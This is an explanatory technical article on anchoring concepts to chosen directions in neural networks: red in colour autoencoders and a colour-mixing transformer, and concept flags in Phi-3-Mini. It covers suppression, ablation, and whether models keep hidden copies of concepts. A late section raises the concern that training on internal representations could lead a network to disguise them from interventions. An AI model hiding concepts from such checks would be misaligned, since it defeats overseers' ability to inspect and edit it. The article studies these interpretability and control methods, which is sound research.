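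An assigned direction may also encode features other than its class. The loss of Mettes and colleagues pulls cat images towards the cat prototype, whatever features the network uses. If most of the cats in the training set are indoors, the network may use sofas and carpets as evidence, and a photo of a living room without a cat may then land near the cats. The loss also doesn't prevent earlier layers from storing information about cats in other directions. Before relying on deleting the cat direction to remove the concept, an engineer would have to check what else the deletion changes and whether a newly fitted probe can still detect cats.

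## Single concepts placed during training: colours and concept flags

An engineer who wants to find or remove one concept can assign a position to that concept alone. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) chose a direction for a single concept, labelled a few examples of it and let training arrange everything else. They tested this with the colour red in small networks that compress and reconstruct colours. After training, they removed red by deleting the direction they had chosen, without searching for it.

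Concept whitening, an earlier method introduced by Chen, Bei and Rudin in 2020, also ties concepts to axes. It replaces a normalisation layer in an image network with a whitening step, which gives the embeddings the same variance in every direction. Rotating whitened embeddings leaves them whitened, so the method can choose the rotation that lines up particular axes with example images of particular concepts. It needs a set of examples for each concept, whereas Sparse Concept Anchoring is designed to work with far fewer labels.

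### The terms of the loss

The networks are autoencoders. The encoder takes a colour as three numbers between 0 and 1 (red, green and blue) and turns it into a vector of four or five numbers, which an added step scales to length 1. The decoder reconstructs the colour from this embedding $\hat z$. The loss is a weighted sum of terms from the following list.

| Term | Formula | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
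| Reconstruction | squared distance between input and output colour | all colours |
| Separation | $(\hat z_i^\top\hat z_j)^{100}$, averaged over pairs | all pairs in a batch |
| Anchor | $1-\hat z^\top v$ | labelled examples |
| Subspace | $\sum_{i\notin D}\hat z_i^2$ | labelled examples |
| Repulsion from a direction | $\max(0,\hat z^\top u)$ | all colours |
| Repulsion from dimensions | $\sum_{i\in D}\hat z_i^2$ | all colours |

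The anchor term pulls labelled examples towards the fixed direction $v$. The subspace term pulls them into a chosen set of dimensions $D$ without specifying where they should lie within it. The separation term keeps colours from crowding together, and its high exponent, 100, makes it very local. Two embeddings 8 degrees apart contribute 0.38, while two 26 degrees apart contribute about 0.00002. Because the exponent is even, the term also pushes embeddings away from exactly opposite positions.

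The separation term, like other losses built from inner products, does not change under rotation, and the decoder can undo a rotation, so only the terms with a fixed direction or fixed dimensions can determine where red lies. A single anchor fixes only one direction, so the other colours can still rotate around the red axis.

The anchor term's pull weakens as an embedding nears its target, but less than that of the prototype loss of Mettes and colleagues. For small angles, the anchor term's pull is proportional to the angle, rather than to its cube as with the prototype loss. At 10 degrees from the target, it is 33 times as strong as the prototype loss's pull at equal weight.

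### Eighty-three labels

Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 autoencoders per experiment, each starting from different random weights, with red anchored to the first axis. They assigned the labels at random to imitate careless labelling. Pure red got the label "red" 8% of the time, and the chance fell steeply for other colours, to about 1.2% for an orange with full red, three sevenths green and no blue. Each network's 96,064 training examples included 83 red labels on average, give or take 8.

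That is 0.09% of all draws, including repeats. The training set contains only 512 colours, on a grid of eight levels per channel, and each network saw every colour about 188 times. The percentage therefore does not show how many colours a person would have to look at. The labels were noisy, though. By the published formula, pure red should have received only about 15 of them, and the rest went to similar colours.

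Training also took a lot of tuning. The weights of the terms rose and fell on a schedule over 1,500 steps, and Fraser and Wielopolski adjusted the schedules by hand while watching the embeddings move. They could not find constant weights that worked well.

Some networks had a second label, "vibrant", for about 108 draws of strongly saturated colours, and the subspace term pulled these into the first two dimensions. The hues then formed a colour wheel in that plane, which made the plots easier to read.

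### Suppressing red by hand

Red's direction is $v=(1,0,0,0)$. Suppose the network embeds an orange at $(0.8,0.6,0,0)$. Its component along $v$ is 0.8, so suppression gives

$$(0.8,0.6,0,0)-0.8\,(1,0,0,0)=(0,0.6,0,0).$$

A colour at $(0,1,0,0)$ has no component along $v$ and stays where it is. Pure red, at $(1,0,0,0)$, becomes the zero vector. The decoder then receives no information about the input, and its output depends only on its biases, the constants it adds at each layer. If that output is a medium grey, the mean squared error for red is

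$$\tfrac13\big[(1-0.5)^2+(0-0.5)^2+(0-0.5)^2\big]=0.25.$$

Fraser and Wielopolski call this a theoretical bound, but it is only the error for one output. A black output would give an error of 0.33, and cyan, red's opposite, would give 1, the maximum. In the network they chose to show, suppression raised red's error from 0.000 to 0.284. They describe the output as dark grey, and a neutral grey at 8% brightness would give about the same error. The errors for lime, purple, black, grey and white stayed at zero.

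Colours close to red lose some accuracy under suppression, which removes a component of the embedding whose length is the cosine between the embedding and $v$. If the decoder responds roughly linearly, the squared error grows with the square of that cosine, so the orange above should have 64% of the squared error of pure red. In the selected network, the square of a hand-made measure of similarity to red accounted for 99% of the variation in error.

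Suppression also spared cyan, which the formula alone does not explain. On an ideal colour wheel, cyan lies opposite red at $(-1,0,0,0)$, so subtracting its component along $v$ would reduce it to zero as well. The published code, *Experiment 2.4.1*, applies suppression only to embeddings within 90 degrees of red. Cyan survived because of this rule, not because its embedding had no component along $v$.

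### Why deleting the axis damages cyan

Weight ablation removes the first coordinate whether its value is positive or negative, so it also affected cyan, which was at the negative end. Red $(1,0,0)$ and cyan $(0,1,1)$ are opposite corners of the cube of all colours, and the network kept them opposite. This happened even without the "vibrant" label, when ablation raised cyan's error by 0.25.

Ablation acts before the network scales its embeddings to length 1, so scaling magnifies whatever ablation leaves of red. Suppose the encoder's raw output for red is $(2,\,0.02,\,-0.01,\,0)$. Ablation leaves $(0,\,0.02,\,-0.01,\,0)$, and scaling stretches this to $(0,\,0.89,\,-0.45,\,0)$. The tiny remainder now determines the colour completely. Red therefore turns into whichever colour lies in that direction, and cyan turns into whichever colour lies in the direction of its own remainder. If the output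 were a random colour, the expected error for red would be 1/3. This is again an average, so the actual error can be higher.

Fraser and Wielopolski added repulsion to reserve the axis for red. One term pushes all colours, including red, out of the first dimension, and another pushes them away from the direction opposite red. These terms were strongest at the start. The anchor became dominant around step 200, and the repulsion from the first dimension had almost vanished by step 750. They also gave these networks a fifth dimension. Embeddings of length 1 in four dimensions can vary in three independent ways, which is just enough for a solid cube of colours, so reserving an axis probably requires an extra dimension.

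The table gives the increase in error for the selected networks.

| Colour | Anchor only, suppression | Anchor only, ablation | With repulsion, suppression | With repulsion, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Repulsion made ablation selective, but suppression worked slightly less well in that network. No neutral grey has an error below 0.22 for red, so an error of 0.21 means the output still had a reddish tint.

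Deleting one direction cannot remove a colour wheel or the circle of months, because a circle spans two dimensions. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vibrant colours to the first two dimensions and ablated both. The errors for red, lime, cyan and purple rose by 0.16 to 0.33, while black, grey and white were unaffected. This method works if the engineer knows how many dimensions the concept needs or reserves more than enough.

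### The best networks and the rest

All of these errors come from selected networks. Fraser and Wielopolski first kept the runs that no other run beat on all three of their criteria: reconstruction, agreement with the intended arrangement, and selectivity. This left 4 runs out of 60 for suppression and 22 for ablation. They then chose the most selective network from each group.

They define selectivity as the $R^2$ between the error after an intervention and a power of the colour's similarity to red.

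| Intervention | Selected network | All 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, anchor only | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| Ablation, with repulsion | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 |

Suppression worked reliably across random starting weights, but ablation did not. The comparison also uses different powers, the square for suppression and the cube for ablation. Fraser and Wielopolski derive the square but offer only a conjecture for the cube. They give errors by colour only for the selected networks, so it is unclear how badly ablation damages cyan in a typical run.

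The variation probably comes from the rescaling step, which sends red in whatever direction its small remainder points. The Manifund funding page *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring*, where Fraser reports progress, says that specifying a target for the deleted colour solved the problem in later runs. That would make ablation more predictable, but it replaces the colour instead of deleting it.

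### Red in a colour-mixing transformer

In an autoencoder, all the information the decoder receives about a colour has to pass through four or five numbers. A transformer has a separate vector for every token at every layer, so information about red can reach the output by many routes. Fraser has since tried anchoring in a small transformer that completes equations such as "red + blue = purple". The model has a vocabulary of 216 colours (six levels for each of the three channels) and a 64-dimensional residual stream scaled to length 1.

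Without an anchor, all the colours were nearly perpendicular to the first axis, as randomly oriented vectors in 64 dimensions usually are. The axis was therefore available, and Fraser anchored red to it.

Each label applied to a whole equation, showing that the line contained something red but not which token was red. As in the autoencoders, pure red triggered a label 8% of the time, and similar colours did so less often. About 0.12% of training lines had a label. Pure red accounted for 31% of those lines, and the ten reddest colours together accounted for 85%.

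Fraser first averaged the anchor loss over all positions in a labelled line, so it pulled "blue", "+" and "=" towards the red axis as strongly as "red". After training, an equation that began with red had embeddings pointing towards the red axis at every position. A transformer can easily produce this result because attention lets later positions copy information from the first. The other colours also drifted towards the axis, probably because each appears as red's partner in some labelled lines. Repulsion from the axis restored the separation between colours, but the anchor loss still did not distinguish between positions.

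A soft minimum does that. Let $d_i=1-z_i^\top v$ be the anchor loss at position $i$ of a line with $n$ tokens. Instead of their average, Fraser used a function called mellowmax, which in this case takes the form

$$L=-\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\beta d_i}\Big).$$

The pull on each position is then proportional to $e^{-\beta d_i}$, so it is strongest for positions already close to the axis. In a line of five tokens where "red" has a loss of 0.4 and each of the others has 0.9, "red" gets 20% of the total weight under plain averaging, 29% with $\beta=1$, and 75% with $\beta=5$. A small initial advantage grows during training. The token "red" is likely to have one because it is much more common in labelled lines than in others, while "+" and "=" appear in every line.

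With this pooling, most of the alignment was at the red token. Manifund reports that when Fraser let either of the two colours in an equation trigger the label, the pull went to whichever one was red. However, only the softest pooling setting kept reddish colours partly aligned with the axis in every run. Orange needs this partial alignment to respond partly to an intervention on red.

Anchoring one concept did little harm to the model's performance. The share of equations completed exactly right was within 0.02 of the share for the model without an anchor. Linear probes also recovered the colours' red, green and blue values about as well with an anchor as without one, although that comparison was noisy. In later tuning runs, the anchor's weight could stay constant throughout training, but the repulsion still needed a schedule, because a constant repulsion with the same total strength lost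 the gradation among reddish colours.

These experiments show that red can be placed on a chosen axis of a transformer, but not yet that the transformer depends on that axis. As of the latest progress report on Manifund, Fraser had not tried to suppress or ablate red in the transformer and had scheduled those tests for the next stage.

### Sixteen concept flags in a language model

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) tested interventions on a real language model. They started from Phi-3-Mini, a trained model with 3.8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream of 3,072 dimensions. They reserved 16 of those dimensions as flags for five concepts (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming), with one to four dimensions per concept. A flag should have a fixed positive value when the text being generated requires the concept, and zero otherwise.

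They fine-tuned all the model's weights in two stages, on about 100 million tokens of text from other language models. In the first stage, they wrote the correct flag values into the residual stream themselves, so that the model could learn to use them. In the second, they stopped doing so and added a loss that trains the model to write the values:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1{16}\sum_{d\in D}\big(h_{k,d}-\hat h_{k,d}\big)^2.$$

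Here $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, $K$ is the number of layers, $D$ contains the 16 reserved dimensions, $h_{k,d}$ is the value of dimension $d$ at layer $k$, and $\hat h_{k,d}$ is its target. The weight $\lambda$ rises gradually. Unlike Sparse Concept Anchoring, this method requires labels for every text. Ye and Cui had these labels because they specified the concepts when ordering the texts. The trained model set the flags reliably from the fifth layer on.

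To steer the model, they overwrote the flags at every layer while it was writing. When asked for a funny story with no flags forced, the model began one about an inventor and a parrot. With "animals" and "dogs" on, the story was about a dog called Rover. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it featured an owl and a squirrel. The flags could also override the question. When asked for its favourite animal with "animals" off and "food" on, the model talked about cooking.

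These examples are striking, but Ye and Cui give no success rate. A count over many prompts would show how often a forced flag fails, including how often dogs appear when the flag is off.

Reserving a few dimensions reduced the model's general ability only slightly. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved dimensions, to 12.04 with 64 and to 12.22 with 128. An engineer can reserve space for a handful of concepts with little loss of general ability, but probably not for hundreds.

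### Whether the model drops its other copies

The fine-tuned model could have kept its original representations of dogs and cats in its 3,056 unreserved dimensions. Ye and Cui tested this at layer 10 by comparing linear probes on those dimensions with linear probes on all 3,072 dimensions of the original model. Finance, which had no flag, served as a control.

| Concept | Original model | Fine-tuned, without the flags |
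|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points for concepts with flags and by only 1.6 for finance. Ye and Cui's explanation is that a second copy of a concept takes up room the model could use for something else, so training gradually erodes the copy once the concept is always available at a fixed place.

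The copies became weaker but did not disappear. If guessing scores 50%, the probe for cats kept about a third of its advantage over guessing, and the probe for programming kept about nine tenths. The control is also incomplete, because the training texts varied systematically in the five flagged concepts but not in finance. Fine-tuning on these texts might have changed how the model represents those five concepts even without flags. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same texts, with no reserved dimensions, would show whether it did.

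The model might also rely on its flags because, in the first stage, they reveal which concepts the whole text will require before the model has read that far. At the start of a story, for example, the flag indicates that a dog is coming even when the preceding words don't. Using the flag therefore improves next-token prediction directly, however much spare room the model has. This would explain the steering without any pressure to save space, and it suggests that the first stage matters more than Ye and Cui's account implies.

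### A known address does not rule out other copies

The main objection to both methods is that a model can also represent a concept outside its assigned place. Deleting that place would then change the model's behaviour in tests but leave the concept available elsewhere in the model. Fraser's case for anchoring begins with the same problem in ordinary networks, where a search after training may find some of the directions that represent a concept and miss others. Anchoring guarantees that the engineer knows one of the concept's locations, but doesn't by itself guarantee that there are no others.

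Scaling embeddings to length 1 gives some protection. An embedding that lies exactly on the red axis has zeros in all its other coordinates, which leaves no room for a copy. The protection weakens quickly as the embedding moves away from the axis. At a cosine of 0.9, the rest of the vector still has a length of 0.44, and even a very faint copy can be readable. In a transformer, exact alignment would harm the model because the vector for "red" also has to carry other information, such as the token's position in the equation. The flag loss of Ye and Cui doesn't limit the other 3,056 dimensions, so it gives no such protection.

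Fraser found separate storage in a transformer without anchors that learned colours both by name and by hexadecimal code, so "red" and "#f00" meant the same thing. Manifund reports that the model represented named colours as single concepts but processed the codes one channel at a time. The two representations stayed separate even when training included equations that mixed names and codes. An anchor trained only on lines with the word "red" might therefore not affect how the model represents "#f00".

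Repulsion could make the problem worse. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of the autoencoder work, answers the concern that training on internal representations leads a network to disguise them by arguing that no term of the loss penalises representing a concept. That is correct, but early in training the repulsion penalises representing red on the red axis, because it applies to all colours. The network first has to encode red elsewhere, and only labelled examples are later pulled back to the axis. In a transformer with spare capacity, the early encoding might persist.

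Even after a clean deletion, a vector's length can reveal what was removed. Suppression turned the orange above into $(0,0.6,0,0)$, which has length 0.6. All embeddings originally had length 1, so the missing component must have been $\sqrt{1-0.36}=0.8$. A new decoder that takes length into account could therefore recover the orange exactly. After ablation, scaling removes this evidence from the final embedding, but the encoder's raw output for red is still unusually short. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that an attacker could use such small values to detect what has been removed.

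The error on red measures only whether the existing decoder can still use the information. A stricter test would fit new probes, including non-linear ones, to every layer and position after the deletion. Another would briefly retrain the altered model and check whether it relearns red faster than a model that never saw red learns it. No one has applied either test to an anchored transformer.

This limits the advantage that Fraser claims for anchoring, which is that an engineer can calculate the side effects of a deletion in advance. The calculation uses the angle between an input's embedding and the deleted direction to predict which other colours will suffer, but it doesn't predict how much of the concept survives elsewhere. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a different method to control where a concept is located. It restricts which of the network's weights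 certain training examples can change. Fraser plans to compare the two methods.

### From red to abstract concepts

Red is an unusually easy concept. Anyone can compute how red a colour is, similar colours have similar numbers, and all colours fit into three dimensions. For a concept such as deception, people disagree about examples, the same sentence can be honest or deceptive depending on context, and nobody knows how many dimensions the concept takes up. Fraser and Wielopolski expect more complex concepts to need a larger share of labelled examples, and expect that many anchors at once could interfere with one another.

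The flags for dogs and programming are a step closer, since they worked in a model that writes ordinary English. They also count against one argument for anchoring concepts from the start of training. Fraser and Wielopolski cite evidence that networks become harder to reshape after an early period of training, but Ye and Cui installed their flags in an already trained model. Still, these flags represent topics, which are easy to specify when asking another language model to write example texts. A flag for a label such as "deceptive" might instead respond to a writing style that happens to go with the deceptive examples.

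Fraser's next experiments anchor an operation, such as a way of mixing colours, instead of a colour. Later experiments move to small language models, with tone, formality and refusal as early targets. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the leading candidate among safety-related concepts. Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research group Timaeus and recommended the project to a funder, supports the general approach but is wary of jumping to concepts as abstract as deception. In a comment on Manifund, he urges more work on simple interventions in small language models first.

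In one planned experiment, the transformer would also learn to judge whether a completed equation is true. Fraser would try to stop it from completing equations with red without stopping it from checking them. This is a small-scale version of a model that recognises a harmful behaviour but cannot carry it out. Placing red on a single axis may work against that goal, because both tasks would then probably depend on the same coordinate, so deleting it would impair both.
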